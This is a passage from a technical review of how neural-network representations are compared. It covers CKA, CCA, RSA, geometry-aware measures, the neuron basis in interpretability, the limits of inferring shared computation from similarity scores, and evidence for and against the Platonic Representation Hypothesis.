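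| Procrustes, rescaled | Rotation, overall size | 0.77 | 1 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 2 | Any change that keeps the neighbour lists | 1 | 1 |
| One-to-one pairing of units | Order of the units, scale of each unit | 1 | 0.71 |

A measure that ignores both rotation and the scale of each unit must ignore every invertible linear transformation, as CCA does. The reason, as Kornblith and colleagues point out, is that any such transformation is a rotation, followed by a rescaling of the axes, followed by another rotation.

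### How the measures are related

Linear CKA and CCA differ only in how they treat the variance along each direction. If we first rescale every independent direction in both layers to the same variance, linear CKA equals the mean squared canonical correlation, apart from a factor that depends on the number of units in each layer.

Williams showed in 2024 that RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. This step takes the table of squared Euclidean distances between inputs, subtracts each entry's row average and column average, and adds back the average of the whole table. Multiplying the result by −½ gives exactly the similarity table that CKA uses. In our example, Pearson's correlation between the two lists of squared distances is 0.51. Centring the two tables and taking the cosine between them gives 0.71, the same as linear CKA. So if one study uses RSA and another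 uses CKA, the difference between their scores may come from this step rather than from the networks.

Harvey and colleagues, also in 2024, connected these measures to linear readouts. As *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) summarises the idea, a similarity score measures how well the best readouts from two layers agree across a family of tasks. Suppose we give each input a random target number, train one readout on each layer to predict the targets, measure how well the two sets of predictions agree, and average over many sets of targets. If the readouts may use any weights, the result for layers of equal width is the mean squared canonical correlation. If training penalises large weights very heavily, the result is linear CKA.

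This explains the two scores we started with. An unrestricted readout can recover both coordinates perfectly from either the square or its stretched copy, because in the copy it can multiply the second unit's activity by ten to make up the difference. A heavily penalised readout cannot use such large weights, so it relies almost entirely on the first unit in the copy but uses both units equally in the square, and its predictions differ.

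The score of 1 is right if we want to know whether two layers contain the same linearly readable information, provided that there are many more inputs than units and little noise. The stretching matters when there is more noise. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects every unit, a readout of the sign of the first coordinate is wrong about 16% of the time in the square and practically never in the stretched copy. The sign of the second coordinate is equally hard to read in both. The score of 0.71 is better if we want to know which distinctions dominate a layer, or which ones a limited and noisy readout would recover. Neither score shows whether two networks compute the same thing, since a network can depend on a direction with very little variance.

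### The layer-matching test

In 2019 researchers disagreed about whether networks with the same design learned similar representations from different random starting weights. Earlier work with CCA and related methods had found little similarity between their intermediate layers. Kornblith and colleagues suspected that the measures were flawed, and proposed a sanity check. When a layer in one network is compared with every layer in another network of the same design, the layer in the same position should score as the most similar.

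"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested whether each measure could match a layer in one network to the same layer in another. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 15.1% for the better version of SVCCA and 11.1% for PWCCA. CCA scored 10.6% using the mean of the squared correlations and 1.4% using the plain mean. Changing SVCCA's threshold did not help. The numerator of the CKA formula alone reached 22.2%, so dividing by the overall size of each network's table of activations matters a great deal.

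The result was much less lopsided for transformers, the design behind today's language models. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten of them to translate English into German and used 75,804 tokens to compare the 12 sublayers of the part that reads the English. They recorded activations at four points in each sublayer, and at three of these the squared version of CCA found the right match more often than linear CKA did. At the output of each sublayer, squared CCA was right 95.2% of the time and linear CKA 73.6%. The 99.3% therefore doesn't show that CKA is the best measure for every network. CKA did reveal one pattern that CCA can't detect, because the two alternating types of sublayer scale their units differently and CCA ignores such scaling.

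Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani repeated the convolutional test with 1,024 pictures and a slightly stricter rule for a correct match. Linear CKA again did best, at 94.4%. Procrustes, which Kornblith and colleagues had described but not tested, reached 66.0%. CCA got 12.5%, the same as guessing among eight layers.

Passing this test shows only that a measure gives the same layer in two networks a high score, because the test includes no pair of networks that should get a low one. A measure could pass while missing differences that matter for how the networks behave. Kornblith and colleagues have some independent evidence that CKA is informative. They repeated a network's layers eight times over and found that, according to CKA, more than half of the layers had nearly the same representation as the last one. When they trained a linear classifier on each layer, its accuracy stopped improving less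 than halfway through the network, so the extra layers were indeed doing almost nothing useful.

They also examined which directions two trained networks had in common. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 units, the networks shared about ten dimensions, one for each class of picture. We may therefore learn little about the other 54 dimensions from a high CKA score at such a layer.

### Curved surfaces and small changes to the input

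Two proposals from 2026 do not rely on straight-line distances between activation vectors. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) starts with an example in which one network leaves a sheet of points flat and another rolls it into a Swiss roll. Rolling shortens the straight-line distance between far-apart parts of the sheet, so CKA and Procrustes measure a large difference between the networks, even though every distance and angle measured along the sheet is unchanged.

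Their method, metric similarity analysis (MSA), compares distances along the surface. At each input, a table J records how much each unit's activity changes when we make a small change to each input coordinate. The table G = JᵀJ then gives the squared length, inside the layer, of any small step v in the input, which is vᵀGv. Two networks have two such tables. MSA finds the direction in which the first network lengthens a squared step most relative to the second, by a factor λ₁, and the direction in which it lengthens it least, by a factor λₘ. The distance between the networks at that input is

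d = 1 − √(λₘ / λ₁),

and MSA averages this over the inputs. It ignores rotation, overall size and any bending that does not stretch the surface.

Suppose our square is a sample from a flat sheet, which the second network stretches tenfold in one direction. The two factors are 100 and 1, so d is 0.9 and the similarity is 0.1. The same pair of layers now has scores of 1, 0.71 and 0.1. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino argue that distances along the surface reveal more about a network's computation. They report that common measures give high similarity to networks that learned in quite different ways. MSA distinguishes "lazy" learning, in which the layers barely change from their random starting state, from "rich" learning, in which they reorganise around the task.

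The method of Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, the Spectral Riemannian Alignment Score (S-RAS), uses the same table G but asks how well a noisy observer could detect small changes to the input. The researchers choose a set of k directions in which to change the input, average G over all the inputs, and only then compare the networks:

S-RAS = exp(−√[(ln²λ₁ + … + ln²λₖ) / k]).

Our example scores about 0.04, leaving aside a small adjustment that keeps the calculation stable. The full version of S-RAS accounts for overall size, because a network that amplifies every change makes all of them easier to detect. Two layers can have closely matching activations and still differ in their sensitivity. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani found such differences between networks with ordinary training and networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to pictures.

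On the layer-matching test, S-RAS got 71.7% with 16 random directions and 93.8% with 768 directions chosen to follow the main variation in the pictures, nearly as good as CKA. A simplified version of MSA scored between 14% and 40%. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani simplified it to make the calculation manageable and treat it as a control, so these scores are weak evidence against MSA itself. Unlike CKA, both methods also require someone to choose which input changes to consider, and a network may be sensitive to a change in lighting but not to a change in position.

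### Should individual units count?

CCA, CKA, Procrustes, MSA and S-RAS all ignore rotation, and therefore any reordering of the units. Kornblith and colleagues defend this by arguing that the weights that read a layer usually start out random, with no preferred direction, so applying a fixed rotation to the layer's activations before training those weights would not change the range of possible training histories. Stretching the activations would change it, because training is fastest along the directions with the most variance.

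That argument concerns the weights that read the layer. The layer's activities usually come from a function that acts on one unit at a time, which makes the units' own axes special. In our rotated square, each unit responds to a mixture of the two coordinates, whereas before the rotation it responded to just one. Most measures in the table give the original and rotated squares a perfect score, and only pairing the units shows the change.

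One-to-one pairing needs equal numbers of units. Khosla and Williams removed this restriction in 2024 with the soft-matching distance, in which a unit can divide its match among several units in the other network. If xᵢ and yⱼ are the activities of two units across all the inputs, the distance is given by

d² = min over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖².

The entries of P are the shares, which can't be negative, and every unit within a network gets the same total share. This distance ignores the order of the units but not rotation. Whether sensitivity to rotation is an advantage depends on whether individual units mean anything.

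Until recently, many researchers who study the inner workings of language models thought that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, as Nguyen, McLean and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, wrote. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to re-express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoders and found that a model's own neurons give an equally sparse description. They then used neurons directly to trace the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

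This comparison bears on rotation more directly than Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Cammarata says the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. One of his neurons first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts such growth as one job with offshoots. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks this definition is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The improvement since 2023 is also hard to measure. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the two figures in the much-quoted rise from 1.7% to 90% aren't comparable. The Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison within the older model GPT-2 XL, where the figure was 1.7% of neurons in 2023 and is now about 70% of a random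 sample of 500.

A better test of a description is whether it predicts anything. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They then switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

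Shone and Dunlap, in Anthropic's fellows programme, study what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author, and in both cases it adds "John". They also found that what a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they selected neurons and used them to steer models, which worked about as well as methods that require training. The neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

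Some of the apparent order may come from elsewhere in the model. inneratom-ai examined mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. In two such models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

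Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, the neurons of two networks need not match. Cammarata found that in small image models one neuron may respond to many kinds of car, while in larger ones separate neurons respond to particular kinds. Soft matching could divide the general car neuron among the specific ones, but the distance would still not be zero, because their activities differ. CKA might give the two networks' layers a high similarity score if both represent cars close together and far from everything else. CKA is therefore more useful for finding out whether the networks organise pictures alike, while transferring a finding about a particular neuron from one network to the other would require a neuron-by-neuron comparison such as soft matching.

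Unit-by-unit comparison seems less justified for brains. UA.News' *Most neurons in the mouse cortex found to be versatile* describes an analysis of recordings from 43 areas of the mouse cortex during the same task. Most neurons responded to several kinds of information, and their activity patterns rarely matched those of other neurons. Neurons in areas that first receive sensory input were more specialised, so the case for matching individual cells is probably strongest there.

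Ignoring rotation is also easier to justify in some parts of a language model than in others. A function acts separately on each of the neurons in these studies, so their axes matter. Each neuron then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activity, to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. No such function acts on the separate coordinates of the stream, so rotating it and adjusting the weights that write to it and read from it would leave the model's answers practically the same. CKA and Procrustes therefore discard very little when they compare residual streams, but when they compare neurons they discard the axes on which the 2026 evidence depends.

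## Do networks with similar representations compute the same thing?

Two networks can have nearly the same representational geometry and still compute different functions, where a network's function is the output it gives for each input. Networks that compute the same function can also have very different geometries. A similarity score alone therefore doesn't show whether two networks work alike, although researchers usually want to conclude that they do from a high score and that they don't from a low one.

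### One function, many geometries

A network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear step turns an input x into a hidden activation vector W₁x, then multiplies that by W₂ to get the output, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. If the network has two inputs and two hidden units, and both layers pass their input through unchanged, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The similarity of these vectors (the sum of their unit-by-unit products, as in CKA but without centring) is 0.

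Changing W₁ so that the first unit carries the sum of the two inputs makes the activation vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a similarity of 1. If W₂ then subtracts the second unit from the first, the output stays the same. As in the argument for CCA's invariance, W₂ can undo any invertible linear transformation of the hidden layer.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every set of weights with which such a network solves a task as well as possible. They distinguish four types of solution by what the weights minimise besides the training error. "Size" in the table means the sum of the squared entries.

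| Solution type | What it also minimises | Do the training data fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall mapping W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Yes |

A least-squares solution ignores any input direction that never occurred in training, but this restricts only the overall mapping, so the hidden layer stays almost as free as before. A single hidden unit whose two weights must multiply to 6 shows why the last two types are stricter. The sum of the squared weights is 37 for weights of 1 and 6, and 13 for weights of 2 and 3. It reaches its minimum of 12 when both weights are √6, or about 2.45, and the only freedom left is to flip both signs. In a larger network, the equivalent freedom is to rotate or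 reflect the hidden layer, which doesn't change the similarity matrix.

Braun and colleagues used a task in which a network has to give each item's place in a tree of categories. They found a general linear solution whose hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. It answers every item correctly, but its similarity matrix doesn't reflect the tree. Even the two minimum-norm solutions have somewhat different similarity matrices. The minimum representation-norm solution's matrix reproduces the tree, while the minimum weight-norm solution's matrix mixes the tree with the similarities among the inputs.

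They then let networks drift among equally good solutions and compared them. When one network's similarity matrix could change, the RSA score fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. How well one layer could linearly predict another depended mainly on the types of solution involved, and only slightly on whether the functions matched.

This would matter little if training always led to the stricter types, and there is some reason to expect training to favour them. Braun and colleagues prove that minimum representation-norm solutions are affected least when small random errors disturb the weights. Training methods that keep weights small favour similar solutions. Neither noise in the inputs nor accuracy on new data selects for a fixed geometry. I would therefore read the elephant example as proof of what is possible rather than of what is typical.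 Such reshaping is also possible in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted label for any image in the training set.

### Turning the ring

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives a less contrived example of how a low similarity score can mislead. The stimuli are directions around a circle, and four neurons have preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activity is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The task does not fix the first neuron's preferred direction, so we can rotate all four preferred directions together by any angle φ.

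| Stimulus | Activation vector, φ = 0° | Activation vector, φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| East | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| North | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| West | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| South | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

At 0 degrees each stimulus activates one neuron, so east and north have a similarity of 0. At 45 degrees each stimulus activates two neurons and shares one with each neighbour, so the similarity is 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. For angles φ up to 90 degrees, the similarity is sin φ cos φ. At 0 degrees all four stimuli are the same distance apart, so an RDM of just these four would not show a ring. At 45 degrees neighbours are 1 apart and opposites are 1.41 apart. Linear CKA between the two versions is 0.82 on these four stimuli.

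A linear readout still recovers every direction perfectly at any angle. If h₁ to h₄ are the four activities, the east-west coordinate of the stimulus is

cos φ (h₁ − h₃) − sin φ (h₂ − h₄),

and the north-south coordinate is

sin φ (h₁ − h₃) + cos φ (h₂ − h₄).

For east at 45 degrees, these give the correct values, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Rotation-invariant measures don't help here because turning the neurons' preferred directions doesn't simply rotate the cloud of activation vectors. The cosine's cut-off at zero bends the ring differently at each angle.

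Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such a turn makes no difference to any task that treats all directions alike, provided the readout turns with it. It can matter for other tasks. Suppose the task is to separate east and west from north and south. At 0 degrees, a linear readout can do this by adding the first and third neurons and subtracting the other two. At 45 degrees, no linear readout can, because the activation vectors for east and west have the same sum as those for north and south. Whether the change in geometry matters therefore depends on how the layer is used, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth don't treat the sensitivity of similarity matrices as always a fault.

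The effect shrinks quickly as the number of neurons grows. If each neuron still covers half the circle and the number of neurons n is a multiple of four, the similarity (rescaled so that identical stimuli score 1) varies over a range of (2/n) tan(π/n). This range is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.004 for forty. Narrower tuning makes the range larger. Training can also make the effect larger, even in a network that starts with many neurons. In one simulation, 15 neurons gradually lined up along four directions, and in another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons.

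The effect also appeared when Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks to reproduce rotated copies of a handwritten Japanese character. Among the networks with 15 active units, the error had no clear relation to the angle at which the units settled. But the further apart two networks' angles were, the lower their CKA, with a correlation of −0.91. Someone who saw only the CKA scores might have concluded that the networks had learned different solutions.

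### Moving points without changing the answers

Davari, Horoi and colleagues had already shown in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022) that CKA can be low between two layers even when the same linear classifier works well on both. They took the last hidden layer of an image classifier and moved the activation vectors of some images a long way, in a direction that didn't cross any boundary between classes. CKA between the original and altered layers fell towards 0, although one linear classifier was over 90% accurate on both.

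They also derived where linear CKA ends up as the distance grows. If ρ is the share of points that stay put (at most half), m is the average of those points and D is the effective number of dimensions, the limit is

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖m‖² / average of ‖x‖²] × √D.

For the square with corners at (±1, ±1), sliding the two right-hand corners far to the right gives 1 × ½ × √2, or 0.71. That is a mild drop, but the first factor becomes tiny when the two groups are very unequal in size. If a single point moves away from 10,000 others, that factor is about 0.0001, so one outlier can make two otherwise identical layers look unrelated.

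In a second experiment, Davari and colleagues trained a network to preserve its outputs while making its table of CKA scores between layers resemble a chosen picture. The resulting pictures included a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. Accuracy started at 85.9% and stayed above 85%. When they instead increased the similarity between all the layers, training did this by moving part of one class away from everything else, as expected from the formula.

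These are deliberate manipulations, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications. But outliers do occur, and the paper cites Nguyen and colleagues, who traced high CKA scores among the later layers of large networks to a few dominant data points. A low score alone is weak evidence that two networks do different things. Checking for outliers before interpreting a score takes little work, and comparing several measures also helps.

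### A hard feature behind an easy one

High similarity scores can also mislead. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt removed directions from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with those along which the activations varied least. They counted a change as detectable once the altered layer was further from the original than the same layer of a separately trained BERT was. With CKA, the change was detectable only after they had removed 97% of the directions. By then, a linear readout's accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). With Procrustes distance, the change was detectable earlier, when about 85% of the directions were gone and accuracy was 70%.

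The small directions clearly held something useful. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied what networks tend to represent in such directions. They trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones to answer two unrelated questions about each list. The easy question was whether one particular input was a 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new lists, with the same kind of linear readout from the last hidden layer.

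Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found in *Representation biases* that the easy feature alone predicted over 50% of the variance in that layer's activations, while the hard feature alone predicted about 5%. A plot of the two directions with the most variance shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no sign of the hard feature.

A small example shows how this affects RSA. It has four inputs, one for each combination of answers, and ignores all other variation. If the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one, the inputs lie at the corners of a rectangle about 3.2 times as long as it is high. The squared distances are 1 between inputs that differ only in the hard feature, 10 between those that differ only in the easy one, and 11 between those that differ in both. The Pearson correlation between these distances and those of a network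 that represents only the easy feature is above 0.99. For a network that represents only the hard feature, it is −0.42. If the rectangle were a square, both correlations would be 0.5. A linear readout can recover the hard feature perfectly from either the rectangle or the square.

Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Networks that computed both features looked very similar under RSA to networks trained only on the easy question, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard question didn't look particularly similar even to each other.

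The order of learning partly explains the gap in variance between the easy and hard features. The network learns the easy feature first, and that feature's share of the variance keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. To test this explanation, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, and found that the gap narrowed but didn't close.

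Networks can compute some features in more ways than others. A network can represent the value of one input in essentially one way, up to a linear transformation, but it can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that aren't linear transformations of each other. The simplest example is "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network might compute it with units for "at least one" and "not both", and another with units for "only the first" and "only the second".

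| Inputs | "At least one", "not both" | "Only the first", "only the second" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first network gives 0, 1 and 1, 0 the same activation vector, and the second gives 0, 0 and 1, 1 the same vector. Each layer loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no transformation can turn either layer into the other. Both networks get every answer right by summing their units (and subtracting 1, in the first network), yet the Spearman correlation between their distances is −1, the lowest possible value.

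A larger network may use several such schemes at once, which spreads the hard feature over many directions. To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance they could predict from the exact pattern of the four relevant inputs, which covers every possible scheme. A large gap remained when the networks had learned both features together, but it vanished when they had learned the hard feature first. So the two causes together explain most of the bias. Similar biases appeared in transformers and convolutional networks, and a feature's frequency in the training data could also produce them. However, some combinations of network and task weakened or even reversed the pattern.

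RSA finds a real similarity between these networks. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the easy feature plays a causal role, and that the network trained on both questions looks like the one trained on the easy question because they share a computation. But it would be a mistake to infer that they share all their computations. The same mistake is possible with brains. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that simple features, which almost any training would produce, may help explain why Conwell and colleagues found that very different networks predict brain activity about equally well. They also worry about estimating the noise ceiling by comparing people with each other. If two people represent a hard feature in incompatible ways, the mismatch counts as noise, and a model without that feature could still reach the ceiling.

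### Different cues, same distances

In the two-feature network, the matching geometry did reflect something in common. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, however, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built pairs of networks that rely on entirely different cues. One network was an ordinary classifier of small photographs in ten classes. For the other, they added a single pixel to each picture, in a position that gave away the class. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them mimicked the distances between classes in the first network. The second network learned to rely on the pixel, sorting pictures perfectly with it but doing little better than chance without it.

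When the test pictures contained the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was almost as high as between two ordinary classifiers. Networks trained with pixel positions that didn't mimic the distances scored much lower. Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, replacing the pixel with a small patch. A network that depended on the patch matched the recordings as well as an ordinary network did.

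It is fair to object that the experimenters rigged these positions by copying them from the geometry they wanted to match. Their last experiment partly answers this. They placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of categories, with animate categories near each other, faces near other faces, and so on, and the resulting network matched human brain scans as well as an ordinary network did. Many properties of real pictures might follow the same hierarchy, because cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture. Dujmović and colleagues haven't identified such a confound behind any published result, and they say they are criticising the inferences people draw from RSA, not RSA itself. The score dropped sharply when the test pictures lacked the pixel, so changing the stimuli can expose a confound if somebody suspects it.

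Networks that process the same images and give nearly the same answers can still be organised differently inside. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained digit classifiers while encouraging each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The specialised networks were as similar to ordinary networks as ordinary networks were to each other, with a CKA of 0.976 in both cases, and RSA and Procrustes scores didn't differ significantly either. Yet the pathways for different digits were more separate in the specialised networks, which were also slightly less accurate on heavily blurred images (28% versus 32%).

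RSA and CKA predictably missed the specialisation, since neither measures how a layer divides its work among units. The result on blurred images is more interesting because it is a small difference in function. Bertram and colleagues conclude that such scores are informative about what we can read out of a layer for a given set of stimuli, but don't establish how the layer is organised.

### How similar is similar enough?

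There is a point at which similarity does guarantee function. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define similarity by how well one layer can reconstruct another. They first choose which transformations to allow, such as rotations or all linear maps. The score from layer A to layer B is then

S = 1 − (average squared error of the best reconstruction of B from A) / (variance of B),

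and the similarity of the two layers is the lower of the scores in the two directions. If it is 1, some allowed transformation turns every activation vector of A into the matching one of B. We could then feed A's transformed activations into the rest of B's network, and its answers would be the same as before. Joining two networks like this is called stitching.

Almudévar and Ortega tested what happens below a perfect representational similarity score, using 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. They counted functional similarity as high if stitching kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. As the representational similarity score approached 1, so did the probability of high functional similarity. But stitching often worked just as well between layers with low scores. They compared only image classifiers of the same broad design, and included no transformers.

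This guarantee is compatible with the failures above. If a second layer reproduced everything in the two-feature network except the hard feature, it would miss only 5% of the variance and could still score about 0.95, even though the second network couldn't compute the hard feature at all. The guarantee is also limited to the inputs tested. The pixel network and the ordinary classifier mostly gave the same answers on pictures with the pixel and differed only on pictures without it. The proof also applies only to reconstruction. RSA and CKA scores tracked the reconstruction score closely in fully connected networks, but Almudévar and Ortega treat them as stand-ins, so the guarantee doesn't cover a CKA of 0.98.

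### Computing on encrypted data

At the other extreme, a system can compute with information that nobody can read from its activity without a key. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, so a hospital could have another company analyse patient records that the company can't read.

In a toy version that handles only addition, we hide the numbers 5 and 9 by adding a secret number to each, say 371 and 208. Someone else receives 376 and 217 and adds them to get 593. We subtract both secrets, 579 in total, and get 14. The other person has done the addition without learning either number. Real schemes are far more complicated because they also allow multiplication, which lets a computer carry out any calculation made up of additions and multiplications.

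Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, as the extreme case of the gap between representation and computation. Each intermediate result exists in the system and affects later steps, but the encryption is designed so that no simple readout can recover it. We would learn almost nothing about the calculation from an RDM of the encrypted values.

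Trained networks may not hide their work in this way. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses. A neural network has to compute its answer in a limited number of steps, and its solution has to be reachable through small adjustments during training. Braun and colleagues identified an advantage to tolerating errors in the weights, which may also push networks towards geometry that reflects the task. These constraints could explain why researchers so often find readable features and similar geometries in separate networks. A less encouraging explanation is that the networks agree mainly on the easy features. Either way, whether a layer's geometry reveals its computation depends on training and efficiency, which we have to investigate for the systems we care about.

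### Why a better measure isn't enough

Even if variance is a poor guide to importance, a measure that gave every direction equal weight would not solve the problem. The two-feature network needs only two dimensions of its last hidden layer to produce its answers, so such a measure would mostly compare irrelevant directions. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases with cosine similarity, which depends less directly on variance, and they expect soft matching to have them too, because it relies on correlations between units. For the turning ring, a measure could instead ignore any change that respects the symmetry of the stimuli. This requires knowing the symmetry, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth see no clear way to correct for an unknown one.

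Interventions give much stronger evidence, but researchers first have to choose what to change, and they usually choose features they found with the same variance-driven methods. Every intervention on the easy feature would succeed without revealing the hard one. A strong intervention can also hide other causes. If either of two mechanisms can produce an answer, forcing one on will produce it whatever the other is doing, and we may wrongly conclude that we have found the only mechanism.

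Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a complete description of the system's behaviour and asking which parts of it the known features explain. In the two-feature network, this would quickly show that a feature was missing, because the easy feature wouldn't explain the correct answers to the hard question. Nobody has a complete list of a large language model's behaviours, so researchers could confirm every feature they had found and still miss one that matters.

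## Do different networks converge on the same geometry?

Separately trained networks often have similarity scores well above zero, possibly because all good networks end up with much the same geometry. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here the shadows are pictures and sentences, and networks trained on either are supposed to recover the world behind them. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the work began in early 2023, when researchers could see that larger networks trained on more data got better at many tasks, but not why.

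### Pictures and captions

Because vision models can't process captions and text-only language models can't process pictures, Huh and colleagues compared them using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models, and treated each picture and its caption as one item. They then calculated the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10, which compares each item's ten nearest pictures in the vision model with its ten nearest captions in the language model.

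Language and vision models had more similar representations when the language model was better at predicting text, and when the vision model was better. But the highest similarity score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly.

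Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so broad training narrows the options. Second, if a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to come close to it. These two reasons are not enough, because networks that give the same answers can have very different geometries, as Braun and colleagues showed with their elephant. Huh and colleagues therefore add a third reason, simplicity bias, which is the tendency of training to find simple solutions. They expect this bias to be stronger in larger networks.

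They also worked out what the shared representation could be in an idealised world. Some networks learn by distinguishing things that occur close together from things paired at random. With enough data, the similarity that such a network gives to two inputs a and b approaches

similarity(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If cows and grass each appear in 10% of scenes, and appear together in 5%, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm is about 1.6. If every event produced exactly one picture and one sentence, the pictures would occur together at the same rates as the sentences, and both networks would learn the same table of similarities.

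Real data don't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can fully describe a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that two networks' representations can match only as far as their data contain the same information.

### Why larger networks score higher by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that greater width (more units in each layer) and depth (more layers) can each raise a similarity score even if two networks have nothing in common. This is a problem for the evidence for convergence because more capable networks tend to be wider and deeper.

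Width matters because linear CKA adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other. Even unrelated units rarely have a covariance of exactly zero across n inputs. If each has a variance of 1, their squared covariance averages 1/(n − 1). Two layers of d units have d² such pairs, so the total averages d²/(n − 1). CKA divides this total by a quantity roughly proportional to d when d is much smaller than n, so two unrelated layers score about d/n by chance. With 100 independent units per layer and 1,024 inputs, the chance score is about 0.09. With 1,024 units per layer, the approximation no longer holds, and the chance score is about 0.5.

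Mutual nearest neighbours don't have this problem, because their chance score doesn't depend on layer width. If two networks are unrelated, each of an item's ten neighbours in one network has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among its ten neighbours in the other. With k neighbours and n items, the chance score is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here.

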